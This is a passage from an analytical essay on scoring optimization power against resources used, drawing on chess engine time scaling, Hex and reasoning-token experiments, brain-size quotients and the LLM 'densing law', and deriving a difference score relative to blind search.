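The strongest engines gain least, though the pattern isn't perfect, since Zevra is weaker than Fruit and also gains less.

Stockfish's own history is less clear. In one set of very fast games, version 15 was about 630 points stronger than version 7, but it gained only 25 points from 20% more time, compared with 38 for version 7. In another set of tests on the same page, the gain hardly declined, from 31 points for version 5 to 29 for version 17.1. So an engine's improvement doesn't always lower its marginal return. In a forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass (2026) puts the gain for today's best engines at almost zero but offers no measurements.

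### Hex: training against search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied Hex, a game in which the best possible level of play is known on small boards. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins, with no draws possible. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing itself with the help of a search through possible moves. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play each other, with 1,024 games per pairing. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones set its rating to zero and gave weaker players negative ratings.

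On every board, performance followed the same S-shaped curve. At first the networks played at random, and extra training did not improve them. Then the best networks gained about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training computation, or about 150 per doubling. Finally the curve flattened at perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) recounts that Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

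Jones noticed that the middle of the curve resembles a contest in blind search. Suppose each player draws one random number per unit of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time. Those 2-to-1 odds correspond to a gap of about 120 Elo points, so in this toy model 120 points equal one doubling of computation, or one bit. The networks do slightly better, gaining 150 points per doubling. Jones thought the resemblance might be a coincidence, and it doesn't show that the networks guess blindly, but it gives a rough way to convert ratings into bits.

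Jones also varied the search during play on the 9×9 board, from 1 position to 512. Each tenfold increase in training let a player reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the search. If ten times the training adds 500 rating points, so does about 15 times the search, or about 128 points per doubling (calculated from Jones's figures).

### Language models given more tokens

Language models that reason before answering follow a similar curve. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tested two models on 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition while controlling the length of their reasoning. If a model was about to stop early, they added "Wait" to keep it going, and when it reached the limit, they forced it to answer.

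| Reasoning limit, in tokens | DeepSeek-R1-32B, accuracy | Gain from doubling, in points | s1-32B, accuracy | Gain from doubling, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | | 33.2% | |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 8.7 | 41.8% | 8.6 |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 7.3 | 47.1% | 5.3 |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 1.1 | 45.8% | −1.3 |

Each problem accounts for 1.7 percentage points, so the last change for each model is smaller than one problem, but the flattening is still clear enough. A per-doubling score would rate the DeepSeek model far higher with 2,000 tokens than with 8,000, even though it solves many fewer problems with 2,000.

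Zhou and colleagues also tracked how often the DeepSeek model changed its answers. Past about 7,000 tokens, it switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. In one example it correctly counted 220 arrangements, then changed its answer to 198. On another set of problems, graded by difficulty, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and about 7,500 for the hardest. So at a budget of 4,000 tokens for every problem, the same model could have a negative marginal return on easy problems and a positive one on hard ones.

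Stronger models sometimes gain more from extra tokens. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that each doubling of tokens added about the same amount to AI agents' success rates on cybersecurity tasks. Newer models gained more than older ones, as reported in The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. But on HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. Some of the gains on other tests may come from extra tries rather than better reasoning, because the experiment in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) let an agent submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

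*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares two OpenAI models released together, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark at any given number of tokens. Its gain per extra token was about five times the smaller model's on SciCode, which tests scientific programming, but no greater on tau2-bench, which tests agents. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that some tasks are easy enough for the small model to do well on them. Scoring by marginal gain would therefore put the larger model ahead on SciCode but not on tau2-bench, even though it was more accurate on both.

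### Why the weak engine comes first

When thinking time rises from 8 seconds a move to 16, Fruit 2.1 gains 112 rating points and Stockfish 14 gains 24, so a score based on points gained per doubling rates Fruit nearly five times as high. But Stockfish is rated about 1,000 points higher, and with that gap Fruit should score about 0.3% in games against it. Even if every further doubling added 112 points, Fruit would need about nine doublings, or 500 times as long per move, to catch up.

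The own-scale score favors Fruit even more. If Fruit normally takes one second a move and Stockfish takes eight, Fruit gains 121 points for one extra second, while Stockfish gains 24 points for eight extra seconds, or 3 points per second. Fruit's score is about 40 times as high.

Stockfish's 24 Elo points are worth only a fifth of a bit under the conversion from Jones's toy model, so it would rank below blind search. Much of this is due to draws. When Stockfish 14 played itself at 8 and 16 seconds a move, 89% of the games were drawn, compared with 44% for Fruit. If draws are left out, the side with more time had about 4.4 wins per loss with Stockfish and 3.5 with Fruit. On that measure Stockfish is ahead in three of the table's four columns, though it played so few decisive games that the figures are uncertain. Leaving out draws also makes Komodo's decline look smaller. Its Elo gain fell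 by about two-thirds over the eight matches, while its ratio of wins to losses fell only from 7.7 to 4.3. These ratios are calculated from the published percentages. Yudkowsky's question about how to measure output matters here because two sensible ways of counting the same games can give opposite rankings.

The measured gap between two engines also depends on the starting positions. In games of about a minute a side, Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 by 72 points from balanced openings and by 164 from openings that gave one side an advantage, which produce fewer draws. A tester can therefore give a strong engine more room to improve by choosing harder positions. In Hex, a tester can do this by using a bigger board. Each increase in board size multiplied the training computation needed for perfect play by about seven, so a player with nothing left to gain on a 5×5 board may have plenty to gain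 on a 9×9 one.

Scoring the gain from extra computation still leaves a ceiling, because no player can improve beyond perfect play. In Jones's Hex experiments, where perfect play is rated 0, a player rated −50 can gain at most 50 points from any amount of computation, while a player rated −1,000 might gain 150 from one doubling. Yet the first player would beat the second more than 99% of the time. A perfect player would score zero on this measure. So would a network that has barely begun training and still plays at random, because it is on the flat part at the other end of the curve.

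Making an engine worse can also raise its marginal score. Suppose a programmer alters Stockfish 14 so that it plays random legal moves when it has less than 16 seconds to think. Going from 8 seconds to 16 would then raise its rating enormously, and it would come top of the table, even though it would never play better than the original.

Hanson's proposal avoids these problems, because a production function includes the height of the curve as well as its slope. The problems arise only when someone ignores the height and uses the slope alone as a score.

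### Deciding where to spend the next unit

A marginal return measures well the value of using a little more of a resource. Someone with one hour of computer time and two chess positions to analyze should give the next minute to the position where it would help more. Yudkowsky cites the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for the principle that a system with a well-balanced budget can't gain by moving a small amount of a resource from one task to another. Suppose, based on results from Zhou and colleagues, that a model has 8,500 tokens for one very easy problem and one very hard one. An even split wastes more than 3,000 tokens on the easy problem and leaves the hard one short. Giving the easy problem 1,000 tokens and the hard one 7,500 would suit both.

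Marginal returns can also compare different resources for one system. Eight times as much time gained Stockfish 218 points, but using eight processors for the original time gained 179. Anyone who can afford to wait should therefore prefer the extra time. Jones's exchange rate between training and search is a comparison of the same kind, and it doesn't depend on how we value a rating point, since both routes lead to the same rating. Language models show a similar rate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models with ten times the training reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, close to the factor of 15 in Hex. (Ruiloba Portilla describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times, but the token counts give 14.)

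Such a rate can settle whether to use more computation on training or on search. Suppose training a Hex player takes as much computation as searching for a million moves. Training it ten times as long would take as much extra computation as searching for nine million more, but each later move would need only a fifteenth as much search. The longer training therefore saves computation overall only after about 9.6 million moves, and a developer who expects fewer than that should use the computation on search.

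## Animal brains and language models: comparison with what size predicts

Once we know how achievement usually grows with a resource, we can divide a system's achievement by what is normal for its size, instead of by the size itself. A tiny system then scores high only if it beats other tiny systems. *Smart but Costly?* scored models roughly this way for energy use. Biologists have applied the idea to animal brains for more than fifty years, and researchers have recently begun using it to measure progress in language models.

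### Brain mass and body mass

Dividing brain size by body size is the simplest way to correct for body size, but it ranks several small animals above people.

| Animal | Brain as a share of body mass |
| --- | --- |
| Ant | up to nearly 15% |
| Shrew | 10% |
| Marmoset | 2.7% |
| Person | about 2% |
| Mouse | about 2% |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 1.25% |
| Chimpanzee | 0.4% |

The ant and mouse figures come from Carleton University's *Brawn over brains*, and the figures for the marmoset and the person come from BuzzFeed News' *Does (Brain) Size Matter?* (2015). The other three come from *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures*, which gives 1.86% for men. Its shrew figure is based on a 3-gram brain in a 30-gram animal and is probably too high, since a mouse of that weight would have a brain of about 0.6 grams.

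Small animals have higher brain-to-body mass ratios because brain mass grows more slowly than body mass. If brain mass grows with body mass to the power 2/3, an animal 1,000 times lighter than another has a brain only 100 times lighter, so its ratio is ten times higher. Strength scales in a similar way, which is why an ant is stronger for its weight than an elephant.

In the late 1960s Harry Jerison, of the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a measure that allows for this, the encephalization quotient:

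EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)),

with both masses in grams. The denominator is the brain mass to expect in a typical mammal of that weight. For a person who weighs 65 kilograms, 65,000^(2/3) is about 1,617, and multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain of 194 grams. An actual brain of 1,350 grams is 7.0 times as heavy. A 20-gram mouse with a 0.4-gram brain has almost the same plain ratio as the person, but its expected brain is 0.88 grams, so its quotient is only 0.45.

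Unlike the plain ratio, the quotient has no overall tendency to rise or fall with body size, provided the curve fits the animals being ranked. But its numerator is brain mass, not anything the animal achieves, so the quotient is only a guess about intelligence until someone checks it against behavior.

### Testing the quotient on behavior

In 2007 Robert Deaner, a psychologist at Grand Valley State University, and colleagues compared measures of brain size in non-human primates with an estimate of general cognitive ability based on many earlier laboratory experiments. Overall brain size predicted ability better than the encephalization quotient did. *Bigger is smarter* (2007), a news release about the study, reports that correcting for body size may be a mistake.

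Deaner took a milder position, according to an account by Grand Valley State University, calling it "almost certainly a mistake" to control *completely* for body size but saying that some correction is probably necessary. Without any correction, elephants and whales would outrank people, and it would be puzzling that men have larger brains than women but no consistent difference in IQ. Deaner added that the study had too few species to settle the question.

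In new experiments, MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave 567 animals from 36 species two tests of self-control, which *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes. In one, an animal learned that food was always in the same place, then watched someone move it, and failed if it searched the old place. In the other, it learned to reach around the side of an opaque cylinder for food, then had to do the same with a transparent one instead of bumping into the front. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success across species.

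That result probably doesn't extend to all animals. A later analysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates*, points out that MacLean and colleagues found a significant link between brain size and performance only in monkeys and apes (p < 0.01, against p = 0.71 for other mammals). Monkeys and apes were also the only group to do better than chance in the moved-food test. Brain size may matter less in other mammals, or the test may have been too hard for them to reveal any difference. The test statistics also imply that the comparison included only three bird species and one rodent species.

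Researchers also disagree about what the tests measure. *The comparative science of "self-control"* argues that the tests provide little evidence about how self-control evolved. Reaching around a cylinder requires an animal to hold back one movement, which is much less demanding than giving up a reward now for a bigger one later.

Birds are hard to explain using either absolute brain size or the quotient. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, found that these birds matched great apes on the cylinder test despite having far smaller brains. Chappell (2016) notes in *Bird brains* that absolute brain size still predicted performance among the birds. So a relationship between brain size and performance that holds within one group can fail badly between groups.

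Some birds pack neurons much more tightly than mammals do, which is a reason to compare neuron counts instead of brain size. But neuron counts don't reliably put humans first either. A 2014 study found that the long-finned pilot whale has more neurons in its neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, than any other mammal examined, including humans.

### Which correction?

Among primates, the evidence has mostly favored absolute brain size as a predictor of cognition. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* calls this the consistent finding of primate studies, and lists the neocortex's size relative to the rest of the brain as the other good predictor. For carnivores, however, *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* cites a comparison of 39 species in which *relative* brain size predicted problem-solving success, though it describes the whole link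 between brain size and cognition as highly controversial.

There is also a good argument for making some correction for body size. A larger body needs more brain tissue to run it, so if two species have equally large brains, the one with the smaller body should have the advantage, according to *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*. But it is hard to decide how much to subtract.

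*A farewell to EQ* estimates the correction for body size by comparing males and females of the same primate species. Where males are much larger than females, their brains are only slightly larger. Brain mass grows with body mass to the power of about 0.27, instead of the 2/3 used in Jerison's quotient. This weaker correction fits the results of cognitive studies better, and the paper recommends abandoning the quotient.

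The scores depend heavily on the exponent. The next table divides brain mass by body mass raised to four different powers, with the person's score set to 100 each time. It is illustrative and uses rough weights: a 70-gram brain in a 3-kilogram capuchin monkey, 480 grams in a 120-kilogram gorilla and 4.6 kilograms in a 5-tonne elephant.

| Animal | Power 1 (plain ratio) | Power 2/3 (Jerison) | Power 0.27 | Power 0 (brain mass alone) |
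| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capuchin | 112 | 40 | 12 | 5 |
| Person | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gorilla | 19 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
| Elephant | 4 | 19 | 105 | 341 |

Capuchins rank above gorillas under Jerison's formula but below them under the weaker 0.27 correction, and the order reverses at a power of about 0.52. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* cites this pair as a failure of the quotient, because the less capable animal has the higher quotient. The 0.27 correction ranks the two correctly, but it also puts the elephant slightly above the person. That isn't a fair criticism of *A farewell to EQ*, which is about primates, but it shows the risk of applying a curve fitted to one range of animals to another.

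Deaner and colleagues (2000), in *Comparative tests of primate cognition*, found that tests of theories about why primate intelligence evolved gave different results depending on how brain size was scaled. The comparison group also matters, since a person's encephalization quotient is about seven against mammals in general but about three against other primates. By the same logic, an ordinary thermostat and an ordinary chess engine would each score about 1 against others of their kind, so those scores couldn't be used to rank the two.

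Even with the right group and exponent, the quotient may mostly measure something else. Body size accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size among primates, according to *Whatever you want*, so the quotient depends on the small remainder. *Why big brains?* notes that the quotient may reflect recent changes in body size, and cites evidence that brain size has lagged behind body size in carnivore evolution. If a species' body mass halved while its brain stayed the same, its quotient would rise by 59%.

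### Capability density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, applied a similar comparison to language models, with performance on tests in place of brain mass. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective size / actual size,

where the effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well. They calculate it in four steps.

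1. Train six small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on varying amounts of text. Measure their loss, which is high when a model gives the correct answers a low probability. Then fit the formula loss = a/N^α + b/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into test scores. Most of the small models only guess at the answers, so this step uses better-trained models with half a billion to tens of billions of parameters.
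3. Take the score of the model under study and work backward through both curves, from score to loss and from loss to size. This gives the effective size, on the assumption that the reference model trains on a trillion tokens.
4. Divide by the model's actual size.

Jerison's quotient compares an animal's brain with that of a typical animal of the same body size, whereas capability density compares the sizes of two models that perform equally well. Both methods give the same ranking if the reference curve is a simple power of size. A typical mammal with a person's 1,350-gram brain would weigh about 1.2 tonnes, or about 18 times as much as a person. The person's "brain density" is therefore about 18, which is their Jerison quotient of about 7 raised to the power 3/2.

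Xiao and colleagues scored 29 openly available models on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, while MiniCPM-3-4B and Gemma-2-9B reached about 3. The highest density on record doubled roughly every 3.3 months. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports that the peer-reviewed version covered 51 models and found a doubling time of 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025.

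Density seems to avoid the plain ratio's automatic preference for small models. Developers often make a small model by pruning a larger one or training it to imitate the larger one. Of the compressed models that Xiao and colleagues compared with their originals, only Gemma-2-9B was denser. Llama-3.2-1B was less dense than Llama-3.1-8B, although it would have higher accuracy per parameter unless its accuracy were less than about an eighth of the larger model's. The densest models were still fairly small, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 was not among them. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fully training very large models.

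Models with the same density can also have quite different abilities. MiniCPM-3-4B and Gemma-2-9B both have densities of about 3, but the first performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model and the second like a 27-billion-parameter one. Choosing a model therefore requires a measure of performance alongside density, as it does with intelligence per watt.

### What the density leaves out

The formula counts parameters but not training. Llama-1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion, and Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to more and better data. A developer can therefore raise a model's density by putting more resources into its training. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* questions whether the trend simply reflects more computation going into small models, and objects that the reference models are tiny and that the study doesn't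 control for obvious confounding factors. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that test questions may have leaked into training data, and suggest that future versions should measure the computation a model uses to answer instead of its size.

Progress also depends on the test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, from well-known facts to the research fields of obscure computer scientists. Li argues that a model can learn to reason more efficiently but must store arbitrary facts, such as the year a college opened, in its parameters. Earlier research estimated that models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

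Li fitted accuracy to size and release date across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If density doubled every 3.5 months on these questions, accuracy at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. It rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Li found very different trends on other tests.

| Test | Gain at a given size, in percentage points a month |
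| --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 0.82 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.03 |

The SimpleQA figure comes from only ten models, but it agrees with Li's larger set. Li says the result falsifies the densing law. In the *Sanity checking* post, Benjamin and Lawrence reran an earlier version of the analysis and found no sign of the predicted improvement with any of their alternative methods. They argue, I think rightly, that this refutes the law only for recalling facts, which it was never meant to cover. Still, a 2026 model could be many times as dense as a 2023 model on one test and no denser on another.

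### Both ends of the curve

Capability density can still give a trivially small program an enormous score. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program with 1,000 parameters always picks the most common answer letter on MMLU and scores 26%, one point above guessing, and that a reference model needs 500 million parameters to do as well. The program's density is 500,000, against about 3 for the best real models. The 500 million figure is plausible because most of the reference models, which ranged up to 828 million parameters, still scored at about the guessing level. The curve is almost flat there, so a tiny gain in score corresponds to a huge increase in effective size. Excluding models near the guessing level would prevent this, but that would again impose a minimum threshold.

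At the large end, the formula can favor big models. Suppose the reference model's loss is the sum of two parts. One part is 0.2 and comes from training on only a trillion tokens. The other comes from limited size, and it is 0.4 for a billion parameters and halves with every tenfold increase. Now give models of exactly the same design enough extra text to cut the first part to 0.15. (These numbers are also invented, but the calculation follows the formula of Xiao and colleagues.)

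| Actual parameters | Loss with extra text | Effective parameters | Density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 0.55 | 1.6 billion | 1.6 |
| 10 billion | 0.35 | 26 billion | 2.6 |
| 100 billion | 0.25 | 1 trillion | 10 |
| 1 trillion | 0.20 | none | undefined |

The same improvement in training raises a large model's density far more than a small one's. Density is undefined for the largest model, because no reference model trained on a trillion tokens can reach a loss of 0.20, however many parameters it has.

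Li's work is a real example of how fragile such curves are. Companies often keep the sizes of their models secret, so Li estimated them from the relationship between factual accuracy and size. The original scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, but the code set any negative total for a difficulty level to zero. Benjamin and Lawrence removed that floor and dropped 131 ambiguous or incorrect questions.

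| Model | Actual parameters | Li's original estimate | Revised estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 9 billion | 8 billion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 0.68 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | undisclosed | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

The changes hardly affect estimates in the middle of the data, but they cut estimates beyond the largest open model in the sample (1.6 trillion parameters) by a factor of more than six. Much of this reduction comes from the change in the smallest models' scores. Models with under a billion parameters guess a lot, and removing the floor lowered their average score from about 0.05 to −0.39, while the average for models with over 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. This made the curve steeper, so a rise of 0.1 in score now implies 2.3 times as many parameters instead of 4.8 times.

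Benjamin and Lawrence also distrust their own estimate of 1.5 trillion, and present it as evidence that the method is unreliable at that scale. Li has since stopped penalizing wrong answers, and now reports ranges that typically run from about a third of the estimate to three times it. More large open models would help pin down the upper end of the fitted curve, but such a curve will always stop at some size, while the curve for blind search is calculated and holds at any size.

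## Can one formula pass both tests?

A formula built on the blind-search curve, which gains about one bit with each doubling of tries, might pass both tests. It should never rank a trivial system first, and it should give a system no extra credit for running brute-force search longer.

The next table gives the five test systems' scores under three formulas, where O is optimization power in bits and r is the number of evaluations. The plain ratio is O/r. The shifted logarithm, O/(1 + ln(1 + r)), uses Jiang's charge with a reference amount of one evaluation. The difference score is O − log₂ r. These figures and the unsourced calculations below follow from the definitions and are not published results.

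| Test system | Plain ratio | Shifted logarithm | Difference score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat, one decision | 1 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Thermostat, 10,000 decisions | 1 | 979 | 9,987 |
| Three random guesses | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0 |
| A million random guesses | 0.00002 | 1.35 | 0 |
| Chess engine, one game | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.9 | 173 |

The plain ratio ranks both thermostats first. It doesn't reward longer search, but only because it penalizes search so heavily. The shifted logarithm ranks the busy thermostat first and gives a million guesses twice the score of three guesses, so it fails both tests. The difference score gives every blind guesser zero and ranks the engine far above a single heater decision, but the thermostat with 10,000 decisions still ranks first by a wide margin.

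Changing how the formula penalizes resource use cannot fix that last result, because the busy thermostat has more bits than the engine and uses fewer evaluations. For the same reason, no such change could rank a composer above the program that prints ten million zeros. Any fix has to change how the tester counts bits or evaluations.

### Weighted ratios

Another way to help large systems is to give achievement more weight than resources, with a score of O^a/r^b. Chip designers use ratios like this, such as the square of a processor's speed divided by its power, where a = 2 and b = 1. For a fixed job, that ratio ranks processors by energy multiplied by running time. Roberts, Wright and colleagues (2017) argue in *Metrics for Energy-Aware Software Optimisation* that this family of measures, which came from hardware design, is unsuitable for guiding improvements to software.

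For blind search, the weights only move the peak. With n guesses the score is (log₂ n)^a/n^b, and its natural logarithm is

a · ln(log₂ n) − b · ln n.

The slope of this expression is a/(n ln n) − b/n, which is zero when ln n = a/b. The score therefore peaks at n = e^(a/b).

| a/b | Number of blind guesses with the highest score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 20 |
| 5 | 148 |
| 10 | about 22,000 |

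If a is 4.5 and b is 1, the chess engine scores 6.3 and beats a single heater decision, which scores 1, but 90 blind guesses score 50. The engine beats every blind guesser only when a is more than about 5.1 times b, and with those weights a million guesses also score higher than three. So no choice of weights ranks the engine first, even among the four remaining systems, without also rewarding a longer blind search.

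### Deriving the difference score

Search neutrality leads to the difference score almost directly.

1. Suppose a system gets O bits from r evaluations. If it multiplies its evaluations by k through blind search, it gains log₂ k bits. Search neutrality requires the new score to equal the old one.
2. Run this backward, to a single evaluation. A system with O bits from r evaluations must tie with one that has O − log₂ r bits from one evaluation.
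3. The score can therefore depend only on O − log₂ r.
4. If more bits from the same number of evaluations always score higher, systems must rank in order of O − log₂ r. Giving blind search a score of 0 and each extra bit one point produces the difference score itself.

The first step applies search neutrality to every system, including one that starts with useful knowledge. If search neutrality applied only to blind searchers, which start with no knowledge, O/log₂ r would also qualify, since it gives them all a score of 1. The two formulas define constant skill differently.

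| Searcher | O/log₂ r, at 1,024 and a million draws | Difference score, at 1,024 and a million draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blind | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| With a 10-bit head start | 2 and 1.5 | 10 and 10 |
| With twice a blind searcher's bits | 2 and 2 | 10 and 19.9 |

In the difference score, a head start adds a fixed amount, however long the search runs. A searcher that gains two bits from every doubling scores higher the longer it runs, which seems reasonable because blind search would have provided only half of that gain.

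The score also has a simple meaning. If a random draw has probability p of doing at least as well as the system did, a blind searcher needs 1/p draws on average to match it, and 1/p is 2^O. So

O − log₂ r = log₂(2^O / r) = log₂(random draws needed / draws used).

A score of 10 means the system used about a thousandth of the draws that blind search would need. Matching the chess engine by playing whole games at random would take about 6 × 10⁶¹ games, and the engine examined 4 × 10⁹ positions. The ratio is about 10⁵², or 173 bits.

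The score is not quite neutral if we use the exact average for blind search. A single draw scores 1.44 bits and a million draws score 0.83, and the total drop stays at about 0.6 bits however long the search continues. This drift is tiny compared with the plain ratio's, but a single blind draw still outscores, on average, a heater decision worth 1 bit. Subtracting the average score of one blind draw on the same task puts them in the right order. That average is 1.44 bits for the guesser but only 0.5 bits for the heater, where a coin flip is right half the time, so the guesser scores 0 and the heater decision scores 0.5.

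Comparing systems with brute force has a precedent. *Efficiency Theory* (Yampolskiy, 2011) defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms that are more efficient than brute force, and general intelligence as the same ability across many problems. Brute force is a natural zero point because it takes very little intelligence to design or understand, yet gives exact answers to problems that are otherwise very hard.

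Yampolskiy gives no such formula, and draws one conclusion that the difference score doesn't support. Yampolskiy argues that intelligence would have an upper limit if someone proved that no efficient algorithm exists for the hard problems known as NP-complete. But an algorithm that finds the one correct string among 2ⁿ possibilities in 2^(n/2) evaluations scores n/2 bits, which grows without limit as n increases, even though the algorithm is too slow to be practical for large n and isn't efficient in the technical sense.

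### Merging and splitting tasks

The busy thermostat scores 9,987 because the formula adds up its bits but subtracts only the logarithm of its total evaluations. Its 10,000 decisions yield 10,000 bits, and the logarithm is 13.3.

The reference searcher behind that score has to guess all 10,000 heater settings at once and start again if any is wrong. A blind guesser that could check each setting before moving on would need about two tries per setting, or 20,000 evaluations in all, and would score 9,986. So nearly all of the thermostat's score comes from the problem splitting into parts, and blind search gets the same credit when it can use those parts.

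Splitting the chess game into moves has the opposite effect. Each move is worth 5.13 bits and uses 100 million evaluations, so it scores 5.13 − 26.6, or about −21. Taken literally, these scores mean the engine is worse than blind guessing at every move but 173 bits better over the whole game.

The scores are negative partly because of what counts as an evaluation. A blind searcher in this model learns the true rank of each candidate it tries. Looking at one position doesn't reveal the true value of a chess move, so the engine looks at 100 million. If an evaluation meant the full assessment of one legal move, the engine would make 35 evaluations each turn and score zero, the same as an exhaustive search. Over the whole game, it would make 1,400 evaluations and score 195.

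Some systems deserve negative scores. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads. It vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) to keep checking that the coin is gone. This achieves at most 1 bit of optimization. If the AI used 10³⁰ evaluations, it would score about −99, and a coin-flipper that used one evaluation would be a more sensible design.

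As with the logarithmic ratio, trouble returns when a system can use less than one unit of the resource, because subtracting a negative logarithm adds to the score. Consider a thermostat that reads the temperature once in every 1,024 decisions and otherwise leaves the heater alone. It uses about a thousandth of an evaluation per decision, which adds 10 points, so by its averages it scores at least 10 per decision. A thermostat that reads the temperature every time scores 1. Halving the resource always adds a point, and a system that uses none at all has an infinite score. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked whether the principle of least action, a law of physics that picks out the paths of moving bodies, is infinitely intelligent because it always finds the best path. Planets test no candidates, so under the difference score the answer would be yes. (Yudkowsky would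 exclude them on other grounds, since physics describes their motion without mentioning a goal.)

### Why search and copy neutrality conflict

Copy neutrality, which would keep a thermostat from gaining anything by making more decisions, cannot be added to the difference score. The following proof shows this for any score that depends only on total bits and total evaluations and that always rises with bits when evaluations stay the same. The proof is a new derivation, not a published theorem.

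1. Take a system that gets O bits from r evaluations. Doubling its evaluations by blind search gives O + 1 bits from 2r. By search neutrality, this must tie with the original.
2. Two identical copies working on separate problems get 2O bits from 2r evaluations. By copy neutrality, this must tie with the original too.
3. The two results must therefore tie with each other. Both use 2r evaluations, and more bits always score higher, so they can tie only if O + 1 = 2O.
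4. That means O = 1. For a system with any other number of bits, the two requirements contradict each other.

With O = 5, for example, 6 bits and 10 bits from the same evaluations would have to score the same.

Even blind guessers produce the conflict. Two guesses yield 1 bit and eight guesses yield 3 bits, and search neutrality requires the two results to tie. Two guesses on each of four problems yield 4 bits in total, also from eight evaluations, and copy neutrality requires this result to tie with two guesses on one problem. A formula that passes both tests would therefore have to give 3 bits and 4 bits the same score when both take eight evaluations.

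No formula in the score table has both copy neutrality and search neutrality. The plain ratio has only copy neutrality, since 2O/2r equals O/r. The difference score has only search neutrality. Adding a second copy changes it by O − 1, so copying helps any system that has more than 1 bit. A single heater decision has exactly 1 bit, so two decisions score the same as one, but from the third onward each decision raises the score toward 9,987. The shifted logarithm has neither property. A formula that ignored the number of bits, for instance by giving every system the same score, could have both, but it would be useless.

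### Averaging over tasks

The proof doesn't cover scores that also depend on the number of tasks. One such score is the average of the difference scores for each task, which stays the same when a system is copied onto more problems or runs a longer blind search on each one. The thermostat scores 1 whether it makes one decision or 10,000. The engine scores 173 for its game and both guessers score 0, so the average passes both tests on the five systems.

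A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* had much the same idea while thinking about a machine that solves a puzzle with eight possible states. Each solution is worth 3 bits, so two solutions are worth 6, and the commenter found it odd that running the machine twice should make it more powerful. The commenter suggested dividing by the number of runs. For a machine that sometimes stops at the second-best state, three runs might yield 2, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2.33. The commenter added that so few runs may be unlucky, so the expected number of bits is a better measure of the machine.

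Difference scores are logarithms, so averaging them amounts to taking the geometric mean of the savings over blind search. Jiang also combines tasks with a geometric mean, using weights that come from outside the formula, and points out that repeating every task equally often doesn't change the result.

Averaging requires someone to decide where one task ends and the next begins. The table below gives the score per task when each task is a fixed number of choices (heater decisions for the thermostat, moves for the engine).

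| Choices in each task | Thermostat | Chess engine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | −21 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| 40 | 34.7 | 173 |
| 10,000 | 9,987 | 51,253 |

If both systems make the same number of decisions per task, the engine scores higher as long as that number is at least seven. But the formula doesn't require the numbers to be equal. If the engine's task is a game and the thermostat's is a day of heating, a thermostat that makes a decision every minute scores about 1,430 per task and beats the engine again. A heating task of only 181 decisions, or about three hours, would be enough.

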